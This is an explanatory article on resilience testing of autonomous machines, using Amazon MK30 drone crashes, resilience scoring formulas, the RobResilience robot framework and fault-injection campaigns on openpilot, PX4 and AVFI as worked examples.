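# Resilience testing and competitions for autonomous systems under faults and disruption

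## How autonomous systems fail and recover

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts towards a goal without step-by-step human control. Self-driving cars, delivery drones, rescue robots and software agents are examples. Resilience is the ability of such a system to limit the loss when something goes wrong, including something its designers did not foresee, and to recover afterwards. In a resilience test, engineers deliberately cause problems, such as cutting a motor, blinding a camera or putting an obstacle on the landing spot, and observe how the system responds.

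Much of the vocabulary for describing failure and recovery comes from computer engineering, where a joint committee of two professional bodies started work on common terms in 1980. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) set out a mature version. Autonomous machines can turn an error directly into physical movement, which office computers mostly can't. A wrong number in a spreadsheet does no harm until somebody uses it, but one in a flight computer can cause a wrong movement within a fraction of a second.

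### The loop inside a delivery drone

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone, which flies without a pilot steering it, is a good example because US investigators have looked into several of its crashes. It takes off vertically on six propellers, switches to winged flight, and drops parcels of up to 5 pounds from about 13 feet, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

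The flight consists of one loop that the onboard computers repeat many times a second. Sensors take measurements; among them are cameras and a lidar, which bounces laser pulses off the ground to find the height. An estimator combines the measurements into a best guess of where the aircraft is and how it is moving. A planner picks the next manoeuvre, a controller turns that choice into motor commands, and the motors move the aircraft, which changes what the sensors measure next. Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of resilience in machines that couple software to physical processes, writes the loop as three equations:

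$$y_k = h(x_k, v_k)$$
$$u_k = \pi(\hat{x}_k, r_k)$$
$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the true state of the aircraft at step $k$, $y_k$ is the measurement, $\hat{x}_k$ is the estimate, $r_k$ is the command from the planner and $u_k$ is the command to the motors. The terms $v_k$ and $w_k$ stand for sensor noise and for disturbances such as wind. The second equation matters most for what follows, because the controller works from $\hat{x}_k$ and has no access to $x_k$. If the estimate drifts from the true state, even a working controller will send commands that are wrong for the aircraft's actual state.

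### From a fault to a crash

Avizienis and colleagues distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a broken part or a bug. An error is the incorrect internal state that the fault produces. A failure occurs when the service, as its user sees it, stops being correct. A fault can lie dormant until an input or condition activates it, and many errors never lead to failures because the software overwrites the bad value or never uses it.

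On 16 December 2024 two MK30s went through the whole chain, four minutes apart, at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, gives the details. The first aircraft was coming in to land when it cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet. The second did the same at 183 feet. In terms of the loop:

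1. A software update had left the height measurement open to wrong readings. This was the fault, and it stayed dormant until something in flight activated it.
2. The lidar delivered a height that fitted an aircraft standing on the ground. For the lidar this was already a failure; for the estimator, which depends on the lidar, it was a fault arriving from outside.
3. The estimate $\hat{x}_k$ now had the aircraft on the ground. This was the error.
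4. The landing software did what it should do after a touchdown and stopped the motors.
5. The aircraft fell, which was the failure that anyone watching could see.

At step 4, the landing software worked correctly but relied on a false premise, which is typical of how problems spread through the loop. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, calls the links of the chain activation (fault to error), propagation (error to failure) and causation (failure to the next fault). The chain can repeat many times inside one machine before any effect is visible from outside.

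The update's role in the fault is well established, but accounts differ on what activated it. Bloomberg, citing documents from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, blamed rain, to which the update had made the sensors more sensitive. But according to FLYING, the NTSB's final report shows no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB's probable cause, which mentions only "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update".

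The drone's predecessor, the MK27, had a safeguard at step 2. Besides the lidar, it carried two switches, metal prongs that push in when the aircraft touches the ground. A person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the software accepted a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed. Under that rule, the two switches would have outvoted the same bad lidar reading, and the propellers would have kept turning. Amazon left the switches off the MK30. A company spokesperson called it irresponsible to assume that a different system would have prevented a past accident, and said that Amazon had found other ways to replicate the switches. The reply has some merit in general, because voting is less reliable when sensors can fail together. If mud jammed both prongs, for example, they would outvote a correct lidar. But for the reading that brought down these two aircraft, the older rule looks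 better.

Amazon describes the MK30 as having redundant systems, so that "no single point of failure can cause loss of control". Duplicate parts protect against parts that wear out or break independently, but they do much less against a bug in an update, because the update puts the same bug into every copy. Two aircraft fell within four minutes of each other, a pattern that a shared cause would produce. Avizienis and colleagues explain more generally that identical channels can cope with independent hardware faults, while a design fault that recurs under the same conditions calls for channels with separate designs.

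### What pushes a system off course

A perturbation is any fault, attack or bad condition that pushes a system away from normal operation. *Vision Paper* (Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2020), which grew out of a 2019 workshop at Purdue University, sorts perturbations into natural failures of hardware or software, "maliciously induced failures or security attacks", and unexpected inputs.

Natural failures include bugs, ageing parts, wrong settings, programs competing for the same processor, and downtime during planned upgrades. The December 2024 update is an example of a natural failure.

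Attacks come from outside the system and need not touch its software. Bulusu describes RockDrone, an attack that uses a single tone at the right pitch to make a drone's tiny gyroscope resonate. The gyroscope then gives slightly wrong rotation rates, the estimator passes them on, and the controller corrects a tilt that does not exist. Each false correction causes a real tilt, which feeds the disturbance back into the control loop until the drone becomes unstable. An attack also needs a vulnerability, which Avizienis and colleagues define as an internal fault that lets an external one do harm, so an attack and an ordinary design flaw often occur in the same incident.

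Bagchi and colleagues use "unexpected inputs" to mean the unpredictable data that the physical world and human users produce. Things that the sensors miss altogether fit this definition only loosely. In October 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones flew into the same crane in Arizona, one after the other. The first had a planned altitude of about 200 feet, and the crane's boom could reach 300. On 20 November 2026, another MK30 hit a fibre-optic cable and lost a propeller while climbing after a delivery in Huntington Woods, Michigan. The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable and crashed* reports that it ended up on a neighbour's roof, tangled in power lines. The NTSB and the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, are both investigating, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*.

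Some cases do not fit this scheme neatly. Amazon found that desert dust near Phoenix could, in rare cases, corrupt its drones' height readings, which is both a sensor problem and an unexpected environmental condition. Bulusu puts mismatches between the machine and its controller's model of it in a separate category. For example, a heavier load changes how a drone responds to its motors, and if nobody updates the controller's settings, the drone can become unstable even though every part works as specified.

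The consequences also vary in kind. Bagchi and colleagues call a crash or a hang a hard failure, and a missed deadline a soft one. A soft failure can still be serious in a moving machine, because a correct command to brake can come too late to prevent a collision.

### Detect, diagnose, fall back, recover

A resilient response has four steps, and a system can stumble at any of them.

Detection usually means comparing a sensor measurement, $y_k$, with a prediction, $\hat{y}_k$. The estimator computes the prediction from its last estimate and the last motor command. The difference between $y_k$ and $\hat{y}_k$ is called the residual, and an alarm goes off when it exceeds a threshold $\tau$. If a lidar reading drops from 217 feet to zero in a tenth of a second, the residual is huge, because no aircraft can fall that fast. A false reading that decreases at a normal rate of descent produces a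 much smaller residual, and an attacker who knows the model can design false data that keeps the residual below $\tau$. Lowering the threshold catches more of these cases but causes more false alarms, which may themselves force a landing.

Diagnosis matters because problems with the same symptom can require opposite responses. The *Vision Paper* gives the example of messages going missing in a computer network. Sending redundant data may help if a faulty router is losing the messages, but it worsens the congestion if the network is overloaded. The system also has to distinguish a passing disturbance from a lasting fault. One simple method is to handle the error and continue. If the error comes back, the fault is probably lasting, and the system should isolate the component.

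The system can then reconfigure, for example by giving less weight to a suspect sensor or switching to a spare. Some designs also keep a second controller ready. In the Simplex architecture, which Bulusu reviews, a complex high-performance controller flies the drone while a simpler one, mathematically proved correct, monitors it. If the complex controller issues a command that would flip the drone or take it out of its permitted area, the simple one blocks the command and takes over. Continuing at lower speed or with fewer functions is called graceful degradation, while giving up the task for something safer is called a fallback.

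The MK30's fallback is a "safe contingent landing", which can be triggered by bad weather, an obstacle, other air traffic or several simultaneous system failures. The drone changes to vertical flight, scans the ground and looks for a clear spot. An MK30 did this in Waco, Texas, in November 2025, after clipping an internet cable as it climbed from a customer's backyard. The propellers took some damage and nobody was hurt.

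Recovery is the return to normal service. Software can return to a state saved before the error (rollback) or move ahead to a new state without the error (rollforward). Restoring the software doesn't restore an aircraft's altitude, so the aircraft has to stay in the air while its software recovers. Some designs use the vehicle's momentum to keep it going during recovery. For example, YOLO, which Bulusu describes, restarts its controllers as often as every 100 milliseconds to remove malicious code, and the vehicle coasts during each restart. Other recoveries require people, as when Amazon sends a team to retrieve and inspect a drone after an incident. Whether that counts as recovery depends on whether "the system" means the aircraft or the whole delivery service.

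Engineers use several overlapping terms for these abilities. Robustness is the ability to keep performing under a perturbation without changing how the system works, as when a drone holds its course in gusty wind because its controller has enough margin. Fault tolerance is the ability to avoid a failure despite a fault, usually by catching the error in time or by outvoting the faulty component. Resilience is the ability to limit the loss from a perturbation, foreseen or not, and to recover, even if some service fails in the meantime. Usage is not settled, and Avizienis and colleagues list resilience as a synonym of fault tolerance. The wider meaning is more useful for autonomous machines because they will sooner or later encounter a problem that nobody anticipated, such as a cable in their path.

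### Why tests must include the trouble

On the morning of 21 February 2025, Amazon tested the MK30 drone's fallback at Pendleton. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), staff placed a cart in the delivery area, and while the MK30 hovered above it, an employee flew a second drone over the MK30. The MK30 detected the second drone and descended, as it should, but hit the cart on the way down. It came to rest on the ground, then made an unplanned takeoff, began to oscillate and crashed. The sky was clear, with 10 miles of visibility and a 6-knot wind, and Amazon reported no mechanical malfunction before the accident.

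This is the simplest kind of resilience test, in which testers choose a perturbation, apply it and record the response. It showed that detection worked and the fallback started, but that the fallback could not cope with an obstacle underneath the aircraft, and that the aircraft did not stay down after landing. An ordinary delivery in the same weather would have revealed none of this, because the aircraft would not have begun its descent without the intruding drone.

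The parts of a system that handle faults sit idle until a fault occurs, so testing in good conditions does not check them. A thousand smooth flights, for example, provide little evidence of how an aircraft will land after losing a propeller. Avizienis and colleagues point out that checking these parts requires including faults in the test, a practice engineers call fault injection.

Rare triggers make faults harder to find in testing. Most of the bugs left in large, mature software are what Avizienis and colleagues call elusive, meaning that they need an unusual combination of internal state and outside events and are hard to reproduce. If a dangerous combination has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring on each flight, the chance that 1,000 test flights all miss it is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90 percent.

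Redundancy can also hide failed components. If two good sensors keep outvoting a failed one, the aircraft flies normally and passes its test but has no protection left against the next fault. Machine-learning components are also hard to test thoroughly, because nobody can list all the situations they may meet. In 2020 Bagchi and colleagues judged that existing tests of such components covered only a tiny fraction of the possible corner cases.

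Competitions test resilience in public. At Pendleton, Amazon chose the cart, the second drone and the day. In a competition, the organisers control the conditions, and every entrant faces the same task on a fixed date. The common task makes rival designs comparable. The fixed date stops a team from waiting for a good day, and conditions outside its control make it harder to tune a machine to one known obstacle. However, the organisers still have to decide which perturbations to include, and a machine that handles all of them may face a different one as soon as it is deployed.

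## Defining and measuring resilience

Most engineers would call a drone resilient if it loses a motor and some altitude but still delivers its parcel. They would disagree about a drone that loses a motor and immediately lands in the nearest field, and about one that keeps flying without detecting that a sensor has failed. Scoring these cases requires a definition of resilience and a quantity to measure, and either choice can change which drone scores higher.

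### Where the definitions part

One definition comes from industrial control, meaning the computers that run power grids and chemical plants. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, defines a resilient control system as one that maintains "state awareness and an accepted level of operational normalcy" under disturbances, including unexpected and malicious ones. The laboratory illustrates state awareness, the unusual part of this definition, with a chemical reactor whose sensors fail. If the sensors give a very high or very low reading, an alarm goes off and the operators deal with it. If they stick at a reading inside the normal range, no alarm goes off and the controller keeps acting on bad data. The reactor may run acceptably for hours, but it no longer meets the definition. The same weakness brought down the two MK30 drones in December 2024.

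Bulusu extends the requirement to people: operators should be able to see why a failure happened, so that the next design can avoid it.

Other definitions centre on recovery. *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Rimawi, 2025), a doctoral thesis on robots that learn from the people they work with, defines resilience as the ability to bring degraded performance back to an acceptable level. This definition requires a decline in performance, because Rimawi counts an event as disruptive only if it causes a measurable one. A robust drone whose performance never declines therefore has nothing to recover from. The definition also leaves out state awareness, so a machine that recovers by luck would qualify.

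A 2024 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer scientists, considered whether a machine could improve as a result of disruption. *Resilience and Antifragility of Autonomous Systems* (Burton, Calinescu and Mirandola, 2024) reports one working group's definition, under which a system is antifragile if it makes itself more resilient while it runs. Antifragility therefore describes a trend, and another group compared it to the first derivative of resilience. For example, a drone whose resilience score rose from 0.40 one month to 0.55 the next, because it had learned from the gusts it met, would be antifragile but still not very resilient. A drone that stayed at 0.95 would be resilient but not antifragile.

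The seminar also sketched a mechanism with two levels of control. An ordinary controller searches a fixed set of options for a response. When none of those options can handle a disturbance, a second controller, one level up, searches a wider set and replaces the first controller with a new one.

Antifragility is hard to demonstrate in a single run because a tester has to compare two periods, each long enough to contain a fair sample of disruptions. The participants also left open how to keep a machine safe after it has changed itself. Rimawi's experiments suggest that this concern is real. They used a robot arm that learned to classify objects from human demonstrations, with disturbances such as darkness. After repeated disruptions, the arm showed catastrophic forgetting, meaning that learning the disturbed conditions damaged what it had learned about the normal ones, so its performance could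 drop again when the lights came back on.

### The performance curve

To turn recovery into a number, engineers plot performance over time. Let $Q(t)$ be the performance at time $t$, where 1 means full performance and 0 means none. For a mission of length $T$, a common kind of score is

$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \bigl(1 - Q(t)\bigr)\,dt$$

The integral is the area between the curve and full performance, so it adds up everything the system failed to deliver. A perfect mission has $R = 1$. Four other quantities describe the shape of the dip:

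- time to detect, from the start of the perturbation until the system registers it
- depth of loss, the largest drop below full performance
- time to recover, from the drop until performance settles again
- final level, the value at which it settles

Take a 60-second mission. At second 10 performance falls from 1 to 0.4, and it stays there for 5 seconds. It then climbs evenly to 0.9 over 20 seconds and remains at 0.9 until the end. The loss has three parts:

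$$0.6 \times 5 = 3, \qquad 0.35 \times 20 = 7, \qquad 0.1 \times 25 = 2.5$$

The shortfall averages 0.35 during the climb, halfway between 0.6 and 0.1. The total shortfall is 12.5, so $R = 1 - 12.5/60$, or about 0.79. The depth of loss is 0.6, the time to recover is 25 seconds and the final level is 0.9.

The curve does not show the time to detect. Of the 5 seconds at the bottom, the system could have spent 4 detecting the fault and 1 responding to it, or the reverse, and only its own logs would show which. The performance values, however, should come from an outside instrument, because a $Q$ computed from the reactor's stuck sensors would stay at 1 while the real process drifted.

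Whether the example mission's final level of 0.9 counts as recovery or permanent damage depends on what the lost tenth of performance was needed for. *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* (2025) separates elastic designs from plastic ones, which settle into a new configuration after the disturbance, as the example mission does. For plastic designs, it adds a measure called durability, which is how well the system holds its performance in the new configuration.

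The choice of time window matters just as much. Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026), in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, divide the area under the actual curve by the area under a reference curve, the performance expected without any disruption. If the reference is 1 throughout, this is the same formula as $R$. But their window runs only from the start of the disruption, $a$, to complete restoration, $b$. With $Q_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference curve, the score is

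$$R_{\text{window}} = \frac{\int_a^b Q(t)\,dt}{\int_a^b Q_{\text{ref}}(t)\,dt}$$

If the example's window ends at second 35, when performance settles, the loss is 10 over 25 seconds and the score falls from 0.79 to 0.60. If complete restoration means a return to 1, the window never ends. Scoring the whole mission has the opposite problem, because the same dip lowers the score less in a longer mission. A loss of 12.5 gives a score of 0.79 over one minute and 0.98 over ten.

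Analysts often mark the stages of a disruption by hand, which makes the resulting scores hard to reproduce. Strzoda and colleagues therefore trained machine-learning classifiers to mark the stages automatically, using data from 457 simulated runs of wireless networks in which one, two or three of the four transmitters went down. On unseen runs, the classifiers' F1 scores (a measure that penalises both missed and false labels) were above 97 percent for normal operation and the degraded stage, but the best score for recovery was 74.3 percent. The overall resilience scores for the wireless networks were still within 1 percent of the true values, because the classifiers mostly confused recovery with the degraded stage before it, and the formula for $R_{\text{window}}$ does not use the boundary between those two stages. The confusion does affect estimates of how long the system stayed degraded.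 On a simulated airport in bad weather, which the classifiers had not seen in training, the errors in the overall measures grew to between 1.65 and 9.56 percent.

### Equal scores, unequal drones

A drone that drops to zero performance for 12.5 seconds and is otherwise perfect scores 0.79, the same as the drone in the example, because both lose the equivalent of 12.5 seconds of full performance.

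| Measure | Limping drone | Blackout drone |
|---|---|---|
| $R$ over 60 seconds | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Depth of loss | 0.6 | 1 |
| Time to recover | 25 s | 12.5 s |
| Final level | 0.9 | 1 |
| Time below 0.5 | 9 s | 12.5 s |
| Area below 0.5 | 0.7 | 6.25 |

The blackout drone even looks better on time to recover and final level. For a web server that might be fair, since users would reload the page. But if performance means thrust, a drone that loses all of it at 200 feet hits the ground about 3.5 seconds later, and the recovery shown on the rest of the curve never happens. The formula applies only if the system survives the dip. That is usually true of the networks and airports on which Strzoda and colleagues tested their method, but not of something that has to stay in the air.

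As one remedy, a working group at Dagstuhl proposed setting a threshold for acceptable performance and measuring three things: how far performance falls below it, how long it stays below, and the area between the curve and the threshold. The last two rows of the table use a threshold of 0.5, and the drones differ by a factor of nine on the area measure. If the threshold were 0.3, the limping drone's performance would never fall below it.

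The narrower window used by Strzoda and colleagues also separates the two drones, but it is too harsh. Every total blackout scores 0, even one lasting a tenth of a second, which a drone's momentum would easily carry it through.

Success rates lose information in a similar way. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) compares ten methods for controlling household robots with AI models, on 400 simulated tasks. Two of them, Reflexion and CoPAL, succeeded in 56.3 and 55.8 percent of cases, but Reflexion's recovery cost was 4.8 times as high. Recovery cost here means the extra planning, movement and risk between leaving the normal course and returning to it, relative to the work that remained. The extra planning and movement leave a robot with less battery and time for the next problem.

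Recovery cost alone would also be misleading, because ReAct had the lowest in the comparison but completed only 38.5 percent of its tasks. No method was best on every resilience measure, and improving one measure could worsen another. When the researchers modified a system to cope better with high stress, its task completion under stress rose from 0.83 to 0.92, but its recovery cost rose from 37 to 100. With trade-offs this large, a single resilience score mostly reflects the weights chosen for its parts.

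### RobResilience: a verdict while the robot is running

A performance curve is complete only when the run is over, but a robot under attack has to decide during the run whether to carry on, repair something or stop. *A Formal Resilience Framework for Cyber-Physical Embodied Systems under Device-Level Cyberattacks* (Giaretta, June 2026) sets out a theory for this decision. *RobResilience* (Imrell, Miotto and colleagues, September 2026) implements that theory as working software for a simulated robot.

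Before the robot runs, engineers manually label each device 0 (no role), 1 (important) or 2 (required) for every task and every protective goal, such as avoiding collisions. While the robot runs, an intrusion detection system, software that looks for signs of an attack, estimates the probability that an attacker has compromised each device. A device joins the compromised set $S$ when this probability reaches a threshold. Required devices have a lower threshold, 0.4 against 0.8 in Giaretta's example, so that the robot reacts to weaker evidence that they are compromised.

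The software then evaluates three predicates, which are statements that can only be true (1) or false (0):

- Tolerable disruption: $\delta(S) = 1$ if no device in $S$ is required for a current task or goal.
- Tolerable degradation: $\gamma(S) = 1$ if $\psi(S) \geq \theta(S)$. Here $\psi$ is a performance score between 0 and 1, and $\theta$ is the lowest acceptable score, which is stricter when a required device is in $S$.
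- Feasible mitigation: $\mu(S) = 1$ if the robot can isolate, replace or repair some of the devices in $S$ so that both $\delta$ and $\gamma$ equal 1 for the rest.

The robot counts as resilient if $\delta$ and $\gamma$ both equal 1, meaning it can carry on as it is, or if $\mu$ equals 1, meaning a repair is possible. Otherwise it must enter a safe state or halt.

Giaretta illustrates the rule with a wheeled robot that has eight cameras and four arms, of which one camera and one arm are required. An attack disables two spare cameras and a spare arm. The robot continues operating because no required device is affected and its assumed performance of 0.95 is above the threshold of 0.75. The required camera then fails too. Performance is 0.9, still above the stricter threshold of 0.85, but $\delta$ is now 0. The robot reassigns the lost camera's role to one of the five healthy cameras, which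 makes the remaining damage tolerable, so it still counts as resilient.

Imrell and colleagues ran the framework on a simulated PR2, a two-armed service robot on wheels, and attacked it in eight scenarios. The theory leaves the performance score open, and they chose

$$\psi(S) = e^{-(\alpha_{\text{crit}} k_{\text{crit}} + \alpha_{\text{base}} k_{\text{base}})}$$

where $k_{\text{crit}}$ and $k_{\text{base}}$ are the numbers of compromised devices that are required and not required, and each $\alpha$ sets the penalty per device.

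| Scenario | Devices attacked | Required device hit? | $\psi$ against threshold | Mitigation available? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both arms | No | 0.93 against 0.72 | Not needed | Done |
| 2a | Both arms | No | 0.67 against 0.72 | No | Halted |
| 2b | Both arms | No | 0.67, then 0.81, against 0.72 | Yes | Done |
| 3a | Left wheels | Yes | Reported as tolerable | No | Halted |
| 3b | Wheels, arms and grippers | Yes | Reported as tolerable | Yes | Reported both as done and as halted |
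| 3c | Left wheels | Yes | 0.86 against 0.80 | No | Halted |
| 4a | Left wheels, left arm | Yes | 0.70 against 0.80 | No | Halted |
| 4b | Left wheels, left arm | Yes | 0.70, then above 0.80 | Yes | Done, 1.8 s late |

Most of these results match the theory. Attacks set $\delta$ to 0 whenever they hit a device that the task required, and never otherwise. In Scenario 3c, only one of the two conditions was met. Performance stayed above the threshold, but the robot still had to halt because it had no replacement for its wheels.

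The results for the third pair, 3a and 3b, are less reliable. The summary of results lists the 3b task as halted, but in the description of the run the robot completes it after four rounds of attack and repair. The published settings for both scenarios are also hard to reconcile with the reported degradation. With a penalty of 0.4 for a required device, losing the left wheels gives $\psi = e^{-0.4} \approx 0.67$, far below the listed threshold of 0.99, so $\gamma$ should be 0, not 1. If those settings are right, no scenario tested a robot that loses a required device, keeps acceptable performance and then repairs itself.

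The experiments test whether the software follows the definitions, which was their stated purpose. They are much weaker evidence of how a real robot would perform, because they were run in simulation, every available mitigation worked completely, and Imrell and colleagues set the detection thresholds to zero so that the robot noticed every attack. They say the zero thresholds are the most pressing simplification to remove.

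### Who chooses Q and the thresholds

Imrell and colleagues' measure, $\psi$, counts compromised devices, even those with no role in the current task. In scenarios 1 and 2a, the robot's task was to drive to a destination, but $\psi$ did not measure how well it drove. Both scenarios had the same two arms disabled and the same threshold. The robot finished when the penalty was 0.04 per device and halted when they raised it to 0.20. They set the penalties and thresholds by hand, and suggest that future versions might learn them from data.

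Measuring real performance does not remove the choice. In Rimawi's thesis, $Q$ is the share of recent decisions that the robot arm made on its own. When the arm is unsure about an object, it asks a person, which lowers the score. This makes commercial sense, since the arm is meant to save human work. But a robot that asks for help in the dark is arguably doing the right thing, and it scores lower on this measure than one that guesses confidently and wrongly. Rimawi does warn that inaccurate autonomous decisions lead to wasted operations and repeated retraining.

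Rimawi sets the acceptable level at the lowest value of $Q$ seen during normal operation. This has the advantage of being based on data, but the minimum can fall and never rise as the observation period gets longer. A single unusually low value during the baseline therefore makes the acceptable level easier to meet in every later disruption.

Resilience is also hard to measure because most machines have several jobs. Idaho National Laboratory describes a ventilation system in a building that handles hazardous substances. The system has to keep the rooms cool and keep air pressure lowest in the dangerous areas so that nothing leaks out. One morning a damper fails and blocks the exhaust. The controls have trouble maintaining the pressure differences, while the energy-saving software, now far outside the conditions it was trained on, lowers the temperature targets for the working day as usual.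 The laboratory concludes that pressure should have had priority. An evaluator who had picked temperature as $Q$ would have recorded a cooling problem and missed the possible leak.

The people who choose $Q$ are often those whose system is being tested. This is hard to avoid inside a company, which knows best what its machine is for. It is therefore especially important to fix $Q$, the time window and the thresholds before the test and to publish them with the result. In a competition, the organisers rather than the entrants have to make these choices, through the scoring rules.

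### Scoring a safe stop

Suppose a drone detects a failing motor at second 10 of the 60-second mission and lands safely in an empty field. It delivers nothing afterwards, so $R = 10/60$, or 0.17. A drone that crashes into a playground at second 10 also gets 0.17. A third drone that keeps flying over the playground at $Q = 0.4$ until the mission ends gets 0.50. This ranking is a bad guide to what a drone should do with a failing motor, because it favors continuing over the playground rather than landing safely.

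The sources disagree on whether a machine that stops can count as resilient. In Giaretta's framework, a robot halts once it has failed to be resilient. A safety working group at Dagstuhl treated a machine as resilient, at the baseline level, if it stays within its safety limit even as its usefulness drops to zero. The group used "enhanced resilience" for machines that also remain useful.

The disagreement shrinks when usefulness and risk have separate curves, as the Dagstuhl group drew them, with a minimum for usefulness and a maximum for risk. A safe stop falls below the minimum usefulness but stays under the maximum risk, so the task fails but the fallback works. Adding the two into one score would hide this distinction, which matters most to people on the ground below.

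Whether a stop is safe also depends on where it happens. The Dagstuhl group distinguishes situations in which doing nothing is safe from those in which it is not. A robot arm in an empty factory cell can usually freeze safely, but a car in the fast lane can't, and a drone has to make a controlled descent first. Testers therefore have to extend the risk curve past the machine's decision to stop. In Amazon's February 2025 test at Pendleton, a tester who stopped recording when the MK30 began its descent would have counted a successful fallback and missed the crash.

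The word "halted" in a results table needs the same care, because it is a verdict on the run and does not establish that the robot promptly stopped somewhere harmless. In RobResilience's scenario 3a, the attack came about 5 seconds into the run and the halt at about 103 seconds. The software also relabels a task as halted if the robot completes it while in a non-resilient state.

Giving credit for safe stops creates an incentive to stop too readily. A drone that lands whenever a sensor reading looks slightly off will rarely crash, but it will also rarely complete a delivery. Giaretta's thresholds show how easily this could happen. At a threshold of 0.4, the robot treats a required camera as compromised even when the detector estimates that it is more likely to be healthy. If there is no spare, a false alarm is enough to halt the robot, so an attacker who only wants it to stop might just need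 to trigger one. Giaretta's framework does not yet model false alarms. A fair test would include runs without faults or attacks and count how often the machine stops during them.

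## Injecting faults into a system on purpose

In a fault-injection campaign, engineers record how a system behaves without faults, repeat the run with a fault injected, and compare the two. They need the comparison because software sometimes makes mistakes even without an injected fault, so a car that drifts out of its lane after a fault might have drifted anyway.

### One campaign, step by step

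Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, tested openpilot, driver-assistance software that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. They worked in a simulator and went through the usual steps:

1. Choose a fault model. Theirs covered the radar, the camera and the sensors for speed and steering angle. One fault added random errors to the radar's distances, and another made the radar report a car that did not exist. Each fault also had a trigger, such as the moment when the car was less than about 2 to 3 seconds behind the car ahead and closing in.
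2. Record a fault-free reference run, which engineers call a golden run. The car started at 60 mph behind a slower or braking car, in five variants.
3. Inject the fault. A program inserted the faulty code into openpilot and ran the same scenario again.
4. Compare the gas, brake and steering commands with those of the golden run.
5. Classify the outcome. A fault is masked if the commands stay the same. The run is degraded if they change but the car stays safe. A hazard means that the car crosses a safety limit, for example by leaving its lane, and a collision means that it hits something.

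One set of 5,640 experiments used these triggers, and another 5,640 started the same kinds of fault at a random time. At about 4.5 minutes per experiment, each set takes 423 hours.

| Outcome | Guided trigger | Random time |
|---|---|---|
| Fault never activated | 1,962 | 0 |
| Masked | 22 | 365 |
| Degraded, no hazard | 2,340 | 3,641 |
| Hazard | 1,316 | 1,634 |
| Hazard without any alert to the driver | 402 | 877 |

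Rubaiyat and colleagues found that 35.8 percent of activated faults caused hazards under guided injection, compared with 29.0 percent under random injection. But over a third of the guided faults never activated, because their trigger conditions never arose. Across all experiments, guided injection caused hazards less often, in 23 percent of runs compared with 29 percent for random injection. Guided faults also lasted only while their trigger conditions held, while random faults continued to the end of the run. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether guided injection was better timed.

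The finding about missing alerts is better supported. In the guided runs, 30.5 percent of hazards occurred without a warning. When openpilot did warn the driver, the average lead time ranged from 2.71 to 6.08 seconds across scenarios, longer than the typical human reaction time of 1.8 seconds.

The weather results need more caution because openpilot's own vision module was not open source at the time, and the researchers used a simple lane detector they had built instead. Simulated rain led to a hazard in 130 of 140 activated cases, and fog in none of 139. The radar results depend less on this substitute. Corrupting the camera's estimate of the distance to the car ahead caused no hazards in 557 cases, because openpilot relied mainly on the radar. When the researchers corrupted the radar's distances as well, 152 of 557 cases ended in a hazard.

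### The standard faults

PX4, a widely used open-source drone autopilot, includes a command that makes a chosen part fail. Its *failure injection* page lists seven ways to do this, which apply to sensors such as satellite navigation and rangefinders, and in part to motors, batteries and radio links.

| Fault type | What the autopilot receives | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Nothing | A cable comes loose |
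| Stuck | The same value all the time | Ice blocks an airspeed sensor |
| Garbage | Random noise | The software reads the wrong part of memory |
| Wrong | False values that look reasonable | A lidar reports the ground too early |
| Slow | Correct values, less often | An overloaded processor |
| Delayed | Correct values, too late | A congested data link |
| Intermittent | Values with gaps | A worn connector |

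Wrong values are usually the hardest of these faults to detect, because they pass a simple check for missing or impossible values. The false height readings that brought down the two MK30s in December 2024 were faults of this kind.

The fault definitions are slightly different for motors, since they act on the aircraft instead of measuring something. In the newest version of PX4, a "stuck" motor stops turning while its speed controller keeps reporting zero revolutions, so the autopilot can read the failure directly. A "wrong" motor also stops, but nothing reports it, so the autopilot has to infer the failure from the way the aircraft tilts, which takes time. PX4's developers use the same kind of fault commands in their integration tests.

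Computing faults happen inside the processor or memory. The classic example is a bit flip, in which radiation or a low supply voltage turns a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The damage depends on which bit flips. Computers commonly store a number in 32 bits, with one for the sign, eight for the exponent (the rough size) and 23 for the fine detail. In the number 0.5, flipping the last detail bit changes the value by about 0.00000006, while flipping the top exponent bit turns it into roughly $1.7 \times 10^{38}$.

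*AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool, first presented in 2018, that tests driving software by injecting data faults (bad sensor readings), hardware faults (flipped or stuck bits), timing faults (late, lost or reordered messages) and machine-learning faults (noise in a neural network's parameters). The tool measures the share of missions the car completes, traffic violations and accidents per kilometre, and the time from a fault to the first violation. The early results were mostly a demonstration. The clearest was that traffic violations rose sharply when the car carried out its commands up to 30 frames late, or 2 seconds at 15 frames a second. This is unsurprising, since a car at 30 mph covers about 27 metres in that time. AVFI's more lasting contribution was to judge faults by their effect on the car's driving, whereas most earlier studies had tested single components,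 such as the neural network that recognises objects.

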